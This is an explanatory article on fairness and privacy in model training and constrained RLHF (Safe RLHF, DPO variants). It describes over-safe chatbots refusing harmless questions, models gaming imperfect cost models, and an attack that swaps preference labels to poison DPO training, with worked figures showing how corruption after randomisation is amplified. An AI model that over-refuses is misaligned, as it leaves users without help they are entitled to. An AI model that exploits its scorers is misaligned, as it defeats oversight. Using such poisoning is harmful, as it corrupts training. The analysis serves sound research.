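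*Blind Justice* enforces a version of demographic parity by limiting the covariance between the attribute and the model's score. For two equally large groups, this covariance is a quarter of the difference between their average scores. For a linear model, the hospital and the regulator need to compute only the covariance of the attribute with each feature, which is 51 numbers on the Adult dataset. These numbers stay in shared form, and the two organisations reuse them at every step of gradient descent-ascent. Equalized odds would take longer because the organisations would have to repeat the calculation as the model changed.

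Adding shares is easy, but multiplying two hidden numbers requires the organisations to exchange messages, and ordinary decimal arithmetic is very slow. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore used fixed-point binary numbers, replaced the logistic function with straight line segments, and chose batch sizes that were powers of two to avoid division. On a laptop, ten passes through the data took one minute for 512 records, 43 minutes for 16,384 records from Adult and 111 minutes for 65,536 records of police stops. These times exclude some cryptographic preparation that can be done in advance. Training was several orders of magnitude slower than usual, but still practical for logistic regression.

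Accuracy stayed within four percentage points of a conventional solver's on six datasets. COMPAS was the hardest, because the system enforced separate limits for seven sensitive attributes, one of which had only ten positive cases in the training data. The model tended to predict "no" for everyone.

The privacy guarantee assumes that both organisations follow the protocol and don't collude. If they pooled their shares, they could read every patient's attribute. Patients therefore have to trust that at least one of the two is honest, which is a weaker requirement than trusting the hospital alone.

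### The finished model can still leak

Secure computation doesn't limit what the finished model reveals. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a classifier whose standard form contains some of its training records. If ethnicity is one of the features, publishing the model reveals the ethnicity of the patients in those records, even if the hospital and the regulator kept it hidden during training.

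They propose differential privacy for the attribute alone. Neighbouring datasets then have the same features and diagnoses and differ only in one patient's group. This is easier to satisfy than the full-record privacy of RaCO-DP. If the model doesn't take the attribute as an input, the gradients of the ordinary loss don't depend on it, so only the parts of training that enforce fairness need noise.

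The simpler algorithm starts with a classifier trained without the attribute. It counts the patients for each combination of decision, group and true outcome, and adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count. It then uses the noisy counts to solve a small optimisation problem, which determines how often to overturn each decision in each group so that the groups' error rates nearly match.

The guarantee depends on the size of the smallest group. With two groups and ε = 1, the theorem implies that, with 95% confidence, the gap in true positive rates exceeds its limit by at most 4.1 percentage points if each group has at least 1,000 ill patients. If one group has only 100, the bound is 51 points, which is too large to be useful. The actual excess would usually be far smaller, since noise of scale 2 typically changes a count of 100 by two or three, but the hospital couldn't guarantee this in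 advance.

This algorithm has to know each new patient's group when it makes a decision, which may be illegal or impractical. The second algorithm avoids this by using a private version of the Lagrangian game, in which a learner picks classifiers and an auditor raises the multipliers. It randomises both players' moves for privacy and returns a random mixture of the learner's classifiers.

Privacy creates a new trade-off in the choice of B, the cap on the sum of the multipliers in this game. If B is low, the learner can ignore the fairness limit, so the guaranteed violation contains a term 1/B. Raising B shrinks that term but makes the learner's task more sensitive to the attributes, and the bound on the extra error grows in proportion to B. Without privacy, the trainer could reduce that error by playing more rounds, but under a fixed privacy budget more rounds mean more noise in each round,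 so this may not help. Jagielski and colleagues show that B hardly matters if the classifier may use the attribute when making decisions, although their proof covers only equal false positive rates. A ban on using ethnicity in decisions can therefore make it harder to combine privacy, fairness and accuracy.

Attribute-only differential privacy still allows a model to reveal a lot. Suppose 95% of the patients in one postcode belong to group 1. If the model reveals this pattern, anyone who knows that a patient lives there can guess their group with 95% confidence. Differential privacy permits this because the guess would be just as good if that patient had never disclosed their group. It limits how much more the model can reveal about an individual than such general patterns do. The guarantee also doesn't protect diagnoses or membership in the dataset. An algorithm that published the full list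 of patients and their diagnoses, without their groups, would satisfy it with ε = 0.

### Randomising the answer before sending it

Under local differential privacy, each patient randomises the attribute before sending it, so nobody else has to be trusted with the true value. The classic method for two groups is randomised response. The patient reports the true group with probability

π = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

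and the other group otherwise. For ε = 1.1, π is about 75%.

The hospital can still estimate rates for whole groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients and the model flags exactly the ill ones, 300 in group 0 and 100 in group 1. Of the 400 flagged patients, about 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 300 = 150 will report group 1. To work backwards from a reported count R among N people, the hospital calculates

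true count ≈ (R − (1 − π)N) / (2π − 1)

This gives (150 − 100)/0.5 = 100 flagged patients in group 1. The same formula applied to all 2,000 patients estimates the group's size at 1,000, so the flag rate is 10%. A similar calculation gives 30% for group 0.

Dividing by 0.5 doubles the random error in the reports. In this example, the estimated gap of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to reveal a problem. But if only 50 of the 2,000 patients belonged to group 1, even the estimate of the group's size would have a standard error of 39 patients, so the hospital could hardly tell whether the group existed, let alone how the model treated it.

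If the hospital used the reported groups without correcting them, it would see flag rates of 25% and 15%. This gap is half the true one because each reported group contains people from the other. Some researchers regard this as an advantage, because the attribute is less useful to a model trained on the noisy data. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, look for the randomisation that most reduces the gap between the groups' recorded outcomes. Replacing every report with a fair coin flip would remove the gap but make the reports worthless, so they consider only methods that use the whole privacy budget ε.

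For two groups, their optimal method has members of the smaller group report truthfully with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, about 83% for ε = 1.1, while members of the larger group report the result of a fair coin flip. If the groups are the same size, either can be the one that flips the coin. In the example, the gap in recorded illness falls to 7.5 points, compared with 10 under randomised response.

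The method is "optimal" for hiding the gap, but it is worse than randomised response at measuring it. The standard error of the estimated group size rises from 39 to 59. A hospital that wants to audit its model should therefore prefer randomised response.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also prove that making the data less unfair reduces the trained classifier's demographic parity gap if three conditions hold. The two classifiers being compared must be equally accurate. It must be impossible to make either one more accurate without making it less fair, or fairer without making it less accurate. Each group must also have the same share of the data before and after the noise, and their two-group method never meets this condition. In the example, half the patients belong to the group whose members mostly tell the truth, but two thirds report belonging to it. The evidence for the method therefore comes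 from experiments.

Those experiments are fairly encouraging. On the LSAC bar exam data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the method nearly halved the fairness gaps at larger privacy budgets, and its accuracy was close to that of a model trained on the true attributes. With ε = 1, its demographic parity gap was slightly smaller than that of an established fairness method at the same accuracy (11.0 versus 11.5 percentage points on Adult, and 24.3 versus 26.8 on COMPAS). But a gap of 24 points is still large. Noise in the attribute stops the model from relying on it directly, but the model can still use other features that predict it.

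### When privacy produces fairness

These results rely on the principle that if a decision barely depends on somebody's group, the decision rates of otherwise identical people can't differ much between groups. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a bound.

Suppose the hospital's model sees only a randomised version of each patient's group, and two patients differ only in their group. With δ = 0, each possible randomised value is at most e^ε times as likely for one patient as for the other. Since the model sees no other difference between them, their probabilities of being flagged also differ by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.22, for example, if one patient has a 10% chance of a flag, the other's chance is at most 12.5%.

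The general bound covers any benefit or cost of a decision. Let r be the largest ratio between two groups' expected benefits, among people with the same other features. Then

ln r ≤ ε + ln(1 + (κ + δM)/τ)

where κ limits how much the value of the same decision can differ between groups, M is the largest possible benefit and τ is the smallest expected benefit. If a decision is worth the same to everyone and δ = 0, this reduces to r ≤ e^ε.

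The bound is useful only when ε is small. At ε = 1, a model that follows the reported group could flag 73% of one group and 27% of the other, a gap of 46 percentage points. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points with this bound, the hospital would need ε = 0.1, where patients report their true group only 52.5% of the time, so their answers reveal almost nothing about which group they belong to.

The bound also compares only people whose other features are the same. To extend it to the overall rates of two groups, Liu and colleagues assume that the other features are statistically independent of the group. Suppose instead that everyone in group 1 lives in the north of the city, everyone in group 0 lives in the south, and the model flags everyone in the north and no one else. The model never uses the group, so ε is 0 and the bound holds for any two people who differ only in group, but the demographic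 parity gap is 100 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues call their assumptions mild and suggest transforming correlated features to make them independent of the group. This seems too optimistic. Models that don't use the attribute discriminate mainly because of correlated features, and removing the correlation is itself a fairness intervention that usually requires data on the attribute.

Adding noise to the other features can even create a gap between groups. In an example from the same work, a binary feature is 0 for half of each group and 1 for the other half. The model flags members of group 0 when the feature is 0 and members of group 1 when it is 1, so it flags half of each group. A private mechanism then reports 0 for 90% of true 0s and 70% of true 1s. In each group, 80% of people now appear to have the value 0, so the model flags 80% of group 0 and only 20% of group 1. Noise that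 flipped both values with equal probability would have left the rates equal.

Liu and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated robot that had to deliver a confidential document to one of two human resources officers. Three OpenAI models from 2024 read short profiles of "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" and "Mary, 55 years old, American" and consistently chose Mary as the recipient. When the researchers randomly swapped names, ages and races between the profiles, the choices became more even as the noise increased. The test illustrates the principle, but it involves only one pair of invented people. The reported privacy budgets are also unreliable, because the paper sets ε to p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of keeping an attribute, while the definition of differential privacy requires the logarithm of that ratio. The paper also randomises three attributes separately, and their budgets should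 be added if the whole profile is sensitive.

These findings are consistent with the evidence that DP-SGD can harm small groups, because randomising the attribute limits only how well the model can tell the groups apart, not what it learns from each record. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the group can also be harmful in medicine. If the same blood test result indicates disease in one group but is normal in another, a model that can't see the group will make more mistakes in at least one of them. It would violate equalized odds even though it treats identical test results the same way.

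### Proving that a hidden model is fair

A company may want to keep its model secret as well as its customers' sensitive attributes. *Blind Justice* lets a regulator certify the model's fairness while both stay hidden. The regulator receives the customers' ordinary features and one set of secret shares of the sensitive attributes, while the company holds the model and the other set. Their joint computation reveals only whether the model meets the fairness limit, and it took between 0.25 and 0.83 seconds on the five real datasets. The regulator also receives a cryptographic fingerprint of the certified model, from which it can't reconstruct the parameters.

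With a zero-knowledge proof, the company could do most of this work alone. It would commit to a model, as RoFL's workers commit to their updates, and prove, without revealing the model to the auditor, that its flag rates on an agreed dataset differ by at most γ. However, the prover has to know the data, so the company would need to see the sensitive attributes of the people in the test set. This approach therefore suits public test data or data that the company already holds lawfully.

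Such a proof would also require much more computing than an ordinary audit, because it has to cover the model's arithmetic on every test record. In RoFL, workers needed minutes just to prove that an update was small. Running a network of the same size on thousands of patients involves far more arithmetic, although the proving time also depends on the proof system.

Neither certification nor a zero-knowledge proof shows that the test data resemble the patients the model will be used on, or that the recorded diagnoses are correct. A model could pass the test on data from one city and fail it on data from another. A company that knew the agreed dataset in advance could also train its model to behave well on that dataset specifically.

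The company might also certify one model and use another. In *Blind Justice*, a patient who doubts a decision can ask the regulator to check it. The company submits its model, and the two organisations confirm under encryption that its fingerprint matches that of the certified model, then run it on the patient's features. If the result differs from the decision the patient received, the company used a different model for that decision. But this check works only if somebody challenges a decision on which the two models disagree, and a patient wrongly classified as healthy may have no reason to suspect an error.

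## Language models trained to be helpful within a limit on harm

Suppose the hospital also runs a chatbot for its patients. It should answer their questions well without, say, explaining how to make heroin. No formula defines "helpful" or "harmful" in the way that a formula defines a flag rate, so developers train models to predict how people would judge an answer. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide into three stages:

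1. The developer trains a language model to imitate answers that people wrote.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model that predicts which answer they prefer.
3. The developer trains the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward while staying close to the model from stage 1.

Let x now be a prompt and y an answer. The reward model gives each answer a score r(x, y) and predicts that people prefer y to y′ with probability

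1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

An answer whose reward is 1 higher than another's has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is worse than another, but not whether either is acceptable.

The third stage maximises the average of r(x, y) minus a penalty, which is β times the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the stage 1 model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes 2.3β to the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

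### Separate scores for help and harm

When a model is trained on a single reward, the people comparing its answers must weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. For example, they may have to choose between an answer that explains how to become a serial killer, which is more helpful, and a refusal, which is less harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two judgements. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

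The helpfulness rankings train a reward model as before. The harm rankings and safety labels together train a cost model c(x, y), which gives more harmful answers a higher cost. Rankings alone don't set a zero point for the cost, so training also treats each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer of cost 0. A cost of 2 then corresponds to a roughly 88% chance that people would call the answer unsafe, and a cost of −2 to a roughly 12% chance.

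Safe RLHF solves the constrained problem

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

where E is the average over prompts and answers, and the penalty for leaving the stage 1 model still applies. (Dai and colleagues write the limit as E[c] + d ≤ 0, so their d has the opposite sign.) Training uses the Lagrangian, with a multiplier λ that rises while the recent average cost exceeds the limit.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Each round used new judgements, and from the second round on, the researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. The share of test answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise wins, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness when human judges compared answers. On the usual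 Elo scale, these gains mean that the judges would prefer the final model's answer to the original's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

These results showed in 2023 that one training procedure could improve both qualities, though only in single-turn conversations and on a model far weaker than today's. The multiplier's contribution is less clear. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other, while weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. A finer search might have found a weight that did nearly as well.

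The limit also applies to the harm predicted by the cost model, which can differ from actual harm. In the third round, the model correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe. Training can favour harmful answers that the cost model misclassifies as safe, just as it can exploit an inaccurate reward model. New judgements in each round should help to correct these errors.

### What later versions changed

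Safe RLHF requires the developer to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself, which takes a lot of memory and computing, according to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025). That paper's method builds instead on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. SafeDPO (2025) also turns the constrained problem into ordinary supervised learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps a score for harm but replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

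*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images, with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Its update rule multiplies λ by e^(ηλv), where v is the average cost minus the limit and η is a step size. This keeps λ positive, but a λ of 0.1 initially rises about a hundred times more slowly than a λ of 1. If a long safe period has pushed λ close to zero, training will react slowly when harmful answers return.

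Another successor, HC-RLHF (2025), requires the model to meet its limit with high confidence, which protects against a model that passes by luck on a small sample. A later successor, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. A hospital could presumably tighten the limit without retraining its chatbot.

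### What a limit on the average allows

Dai and colleagues originally wanted c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer. They relaxed this to a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about all possible answers. The relaxation matters a great deal. Consider three chatbots under a limit of d = 0:

| Chatbot | Costs of its answers | Average cost | Average of the worst 5% | Harmful answers |
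|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 on 99% of prompts, +50 on 1% | −0.49 | 9.2 | 1% |
| 2 | −1 on 99% of prompts, +4 on 1% | −0.95 | 0 | 1% |
| 3 | −5 on 80% of prompts, +5 on 20% | −3 | 5 | 20% |

All three chatbots pass. Chatbot 3 passes by the widest margin even though it gives the most harmful answers, because its very safe answers offset them in the average. Adding a safety warning to a cake recipe could lower the average cost without preventing any harm. A stricter d helps, but at d = −2 chatbot 3 would still pass while the other two would fail.

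Rare harm is also easy to miss during training. If 1% of prompts lead to harmful answers, a random batch of 128 prompts has a 28% chance of containing none of them. Averaging the measured harm over several batches reduces this problem but makes the multiplier adjust more slowly.

One alternative is to limit the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines as the average cost among the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Under a CVaR limit of 0, chatbots 1 and 3 fail. For training, one can write the same quantity as

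CVaR₅%(c) = min over t of { t + 20 · E[max(0, c − t)] }

For chatbot 1, the best t is −1, which gives −1 + 20 × 0.01 × 51 = 9.2. With t fixed, the expression is an average with one term per answer, so gradient training can reduce it. But only about six answers in a batch of 128 belong to the worst 5%, so the gradients are noisier than those of an ordinary average.

CVaR is still an average, but over fewer answers. Chatbot 2 passes because the mild answers among its worst 5% offset the harmful ones. The result also depends on whether the worst 5% means the worst prompts or the worst answers to each prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, that maximises the average reward over the worst answers to each prompt. If a limit on cost used the same kind of average, chatbot 1 would pass when all its harm came from 1% of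 prompts that always received a harmful answer. The worst answers to the other prompts would still have a cost of −1, and averaging over prompts would again give −0.49.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model, usually the model before this training. For every cost threshold, the share of the trained model's answers above it should be no larger than the reference model's. If the reference model gave answers of cost 50 to 2% of prompts and −1 to the rest, chatbot 1 would meet this condition. If the reference model's costs never exceeded 10, chatbot 1 would fail, however low its average. The condition prevents training from making any part of the tail worse, but if the reference model is harmful, the trained model can meet the condition and still be harmful.

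*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) moves closer to the original goal by penalising the excess cost on each prompt separately. For chatbot 1, the penalty would be 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, because the 99% of answers that are safe count as zero instead of −1. Its experiments on Alpaca-7B track the number of unsafe answers in each batch of 128 as well as the average cost. Training alone still can't enforce a strict limit on every answer, since a language model usually gives every sequence of words some probability, however small. Ruling out an answer completely would require a filter on the output.

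### The price in refusals

The easiest way to meet any of these stricter limits is to refuse more often. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 questions are harmful. One chatbot refuses 90 of these and 1% of the harmless questions. A stricter one refuses 99 of the harmful questions and 10% of the harmless ones, so it prevents nine more harmful answers but leaves 891 more harmless questions unanswered. The stricter chatbot might be better if the nine answers would help somebody build a weapon, and worse if they would only be rude. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) studies the general version of this problem in reinforcement learning, examining when an algorithm can make the worst outcomes safe without giving up the task.

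Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, found that adding more safety examples can make a model "over safe". For example, an over-safe chatbot refuses to discuss the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) because its name resembles acetomorphine, which is heroin. The researchers mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples. As the safety data grew, general ability tended to decline, while safety did not improve consistently.

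Safety depended on the kind of training example as well as the number. With more data, safety soon stopped improving for prompts with malicious intent but no explicitly harmful words, while it kept improving for prompts that contained harmful terms without malicious intent. Tan and colleagues attribute the continued improvement to gaps in the model's knowledge. Llama3-8B trained with their method on 14,000 chosen examples gave harmless answers to 90.2% of real harmful prompts, compared with 77.5% when trained with ordinary DPO on 60,000 examples.

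This suggests that some over-refusal is avoidable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of data. The method also changed the training algorithm, and the researchers tuned the mixture of examples in advance. The safety score measures only how often answers are harmless, so a model that refused everything would presumably score close to 100%. A developer who sets a harm limit should therefore also measure refusals on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

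### Two meanings of privacy

For a chatbot, "privacy" can mean that the model doesn't leak its training records or that it doesn't reveal personal information in its answers. Differential privacy provides the first, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from repeating a secret that a user typed earlier in the conversation. For the second, a developer can score answers for privacy violations and limit them as Safe RLHF limits harm. But a chatbot that refuses to give out a patient's address may still have memorised it, and a differently worded prompt might extract it.

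*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between privacy risks related to the model and those related to the prompt. It reports that models trained to reason step by step are often at least as vulnerable as other models in privacy, safety and robustness, so greater ability alone doesn't seem to solve these problems.

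### What ordinary preference training changes

Training on a preference dataset can affect qualities of a model that the annotators weren't asked to judge. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama-7B on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. After the imitation stage, they trained each model either by reinforcement learning or by DPO. The changes below are relative to the original models and are averaged over all four models and both methods.

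| Quality | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognising 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% better |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with 1,152 biased statements | 150% worse |
| Truthfulness | Choosing the true answer to 817 questions | 25% worse |
| Privacy | Revealing a secret from the same conversation | 12% worse |
| Toxicity | Continuing sentences that invite toxic language | No clear change |

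The privacy test measures whether the model reveals personal information, such as an identification number, when a user shares it, stresses that it is private, and then asks for it. Most of the increase in disclosure came from reinforcement learning or DPO. Li and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons rewards the model for complying with the latest request without teaching it why the information should stay private. Truthfulness also fell and stereotyping rose, and the imitation stage caused most of both changes.

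The ethics and stereotype results may partly have the same cause. The right answer is always yes on the ethics test, where the model is asked whether an action is against human morality, and never yes on the stereotype test, where it is asked whether it agrees with a biased statement. A model that learned to say yes more often would improve on the first test and get worse on the second. Li and colleagues attribute the stereotype result to a tendency to agree with users, but the same tendency would also make the improvement in ethics look larger than it is.

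The results show that a developer can't assume that general preferences will prevent stereotypes, falsehoods or leaks. They don't show that preventing them must conflict with helpfulness, because the models were small and were trained without limits on these problems. Adding a limit for each problem would be mathematically straightforward, but each limit needs its own judgements and probably its own cost model.

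### Mixing privacy preferences into DPO

A cheaper approach is to add examples of the desired behaviour to the training data. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, tested this with DPO in August 2026. For each pair of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

ln(1 + e^(−βm)), where m = ln(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))

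The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It starts at 0, and training can raise it by making the preferred answer more likely or the rejected answer less likely.

Yang and colleagues trained language models on 500 helpfulness pairs, 500 harmlessness pairs and either 0, 269, 538 or 1,076 privacy pairs. In a privacy pair, the preferred answer withholds an invented identifier and the rejected answer reveals it. For each mixture, they trained Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters five times and a compressed Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters three times, for 100 steps each time.

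They measured helpfulness and harmlessness by how often the model gave the better of two held-out answers the higher probability. For memorisation, they showed the model the first part of each identifier and measured the log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of the rest. On the larger model they also ran a membership inference attack, which guesses that a pair was in the training data if its margin m, adjusted for length, is high. The attack columns give the chance that a random training pair scores above a random unused pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the averages for the larger model:

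| Privacy pairs | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Log-probability of identifiers | Attack, all pairs | Attack, helpfulness pairs | Attack, harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1% | 44.4% | −7.3 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 269 | 61.6% | 43.1% | −11.8 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 538 | 60.9% | 43.1% | −12.6 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 1,076 | 59.8% | 48.9% | −31.9 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The privacy pairs appear to improve privacy on both measures with almost no loss of helpfulness, but the lower log-probabilities show that the identifiers were suppressed, not that they were forgotten. The model trained without privacy pairs never saw the identifiers in this training, so it had nothing to memorise. The other models saw them as rejected answers, which DPO made less likely. An identifier that has become far less likely than it was before training might even reveal that it was in the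 data. Yang and colleagues didn't test a separate set of unseen identifiers, so it's unclear whether the models learned to withhold identifiers in general or only these 100.

The attack's overall success fell mostly because the mixture included privacy pairs, on which the attack did little better than guessing. With 1,076 privacy pairs, it worked as well on the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs as it had without any. Smaller numbers of privacy pairs did lower its success on the other pairs, but some of those comparisons involved only 17 training pairs and 17 unused ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and don't claim a formal privacy guarantee. Differential privacy can provide one for preference data, but it reduces accuracy.

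The effect on harmlessness is also uncertain, partly because more privacy pairs left fewer of the 100 steps for the other pairs. On the smaller model, harmlessness fell steadily from 46.1% to 42.7% as the privacy pairs increased. On the larger model, it rose at the highest amount, with wide variation between runs. Every model chose the less harmful answer less than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. The experiment shows how to measure the three goals together, but these models are too poor at harmlessness to show how the goals trade off in a useful chatbot.

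### Does RLHF face a trilemma?

All of these methods average the judgements of some group of people. In *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) give the example of annotators in San Francisco who find a direct answer helpful and annotators in Tokyo who find it rude. They claim that no RLHF system can at once represent diverse values, resist attacks and changed conditions, and remain computationally feasible. They say that achieving a representation error below 0.01 and a failure probability below 0.001 for a global population would need a number of operations that doubles with every additional dimension of context. With 50 dimensions, the doubling alone multiplies the number of operations by about 10¹⁵.

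Sahoo and colleagues give only an "informal" statement of this claim, with definitions and reasons for expecting each conflict, although they say that they prove it. They don't state a theorem with explicit assumptions or derive the bound, and they call their arguments "complexity sketches". They also include no experiments.

The definitions don't support such a strong claim either. A model counts as representative if the training procedure accurately estimates the average value that people place on it. For one fixed model and values between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 10,000 people estimates that average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large or diverse the population. Finding a good model takes more data than judging one, but the definition gives no reason for the amount of data needed to double with each dimension. The definition also fails to capture diversity, because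 a model that most people love and a minority hates could satisfy it perfectly.

Robustness means that the average value stays above some minimum under at least 99.9% of random disturbances. If that minimum is low enough, a chatbot that always gives the same polite refusal could meet all three conditions, since neither altered prompts nor poisoned data would change its answer. A real theorem would have to exclude such cases. Some worst-case problems of this kind are hard to solve, but the particular problems developers face may be easier.

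The empirical part of the argument is more plausible. Sahoo and colleagues say that developers typically collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, often from people with similar backgrounds. That looks too low, since the public dataset Li and colleagues used has about 100,000. But collecting more comparisons from similar people wouldn't make the group more representative.

Training on a single reward can also leave out a minority's preferences, even when the sample is perfect. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The reward model gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a chatbot trained only to maximise reward always gives A. If people value their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, the average value is 0.6, but the minority gets nothing. MaxMin-RLHF, which Sahoo and colleagues discuss, maximises the value for the worst-off group. In this example, the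 chatbot would give each answer half the time, so both groups would get 0.5 and the average would fall only from 0.6 to 0.5. The method requires the developer to know or infer which groups exist, and to decide that protecting the smaller group is worth the loss to the larger.

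## Private and corrupted preference data in language model training

The hospital's chatbot learns from comparisons, each of which contains a prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them, and all of these can reveal something private. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a user who asks about changing medication and mentions being a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease. The prompt contains no name, but the details together might identify the user, and the answers repeat some of those details. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that a choice between two answers to a politically charged question may also reveal the rater's beliefs, which could lead to harassment or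 discrimination at work.

Comparisons are also easy to tamper with. An attacker can turn an example of good behaviour into an example of bad behaviour by swapping the labels "preferred" and "rejected", without writing any text. A single swapped label looks just like an honest disagreement between raters, so the developer can't easily spot it.

### What one comparison does in DPO

To see how a rater's choice affects DPO training, call the two answers A and B, and let b be 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. As before, m measures how far training has shifted the model towards A relative to B, and β is a fixed positive number. The loss for one comparison is

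ln(1 + e^(βm)) − bβm

When b = 1, this equals ln(1 + e^(−βm)), the form given earlier. The model's implied probability that a rater would choose A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−βm)), and a training step pushes the model towards A in proportion to b − p. At the start p is 0.5, so b − p is 0.5 for a choice of A and −0.5 for a choice of B. Once p reaches 0.9, these values become 0.1 and −0.9. Labels that contradict what the model has learned therefore have the most influence, whether they come from a rater with unusual views or from an attacker.

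### Flipping the choices and correcting for it

Randomised response can hide a rater's choice, just as it can hide a patient's ethnic group. The rater's device reports the opposite of the true choice with probability

q = 1/(e^ε + 1)

and the true choice otherwise. The flip probability q is about 27% at ε = 1 and 38% at ε = 0.5. This gives label privacy, which means that the guarantee covers the choice but treats the prompt and the answers as public.

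Ordinary DPO on the flipped labels learns a weaker preference than people have. If 90% of raters prefer A, only about 68% of the reports will favour A at ε = 1. The developer can correct for this as the hospital does with patients' reported groups, but label by label. If r is the reported label and b the true choice, the average of r is q + (1 − 2q)b, so the following number has an average of exactly b:

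F(r − q), where F = 1/(1 − 2q) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

At ε = 1, the correction factor F is about 2.16, so a report of A counts as 1.582 instead of 1, and a report of B counts as −0.582 instead of 0. For a rater who chose A, the average is 0.731 × 1.582 − 0.269 × 0.582 = 1, the correct value.

The DPO loss contains b only in the product bβm, so replacing b with the corrected number also gives a loss with the right average. The result is equivalent to robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024.

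The correction removes the bias but increases the random error. If raters are evenly divided, estimating the share who prefer A takes F² times as many comparisons as without privacy, or about 5 times as many at ε = 1 and 17 times at ε = 0.5.

### Tampering before and after the flip

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies the case where an attacker also changes some of the labels. Its main finding is that the damage can depend on whether the attacker acts before or after the random flip.

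Suppose 1,000 raters compare the same two answers, A and B, and all prefer A. An attacker wants B to look better and can change 100 of the raters' labels.

- If the attacker acts before the flip, 900 labels say A and 100 say B. The flip and the correction leave the average unchanged, so the developer's estimate is that about 90% of raters prefer A.
- If the attacker acts after the flip at ε = 1, about 731 labels say A and 269 say B. The attacker changes 100 of the As to Bs. Each change lowers a corrected label from 1.582 to −0.582, so the estimate falls by 0.1 × 2.16 to about 78%.

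The correction multiplies every difference between reports by 2.16 to undo the weakening caused by the noise. This is right for honest reports and for labels corrupted before the flip, but labels corrupted afterwards have not gone through the noise, so the correction exaggerates their effect. The problem grows quickly as ε falls. At ε = 0.1, the factor F is about 20, so an attacker who changes 5% of the labels after the flip can make a unanimous preference for A look like a unanimous preference for B.

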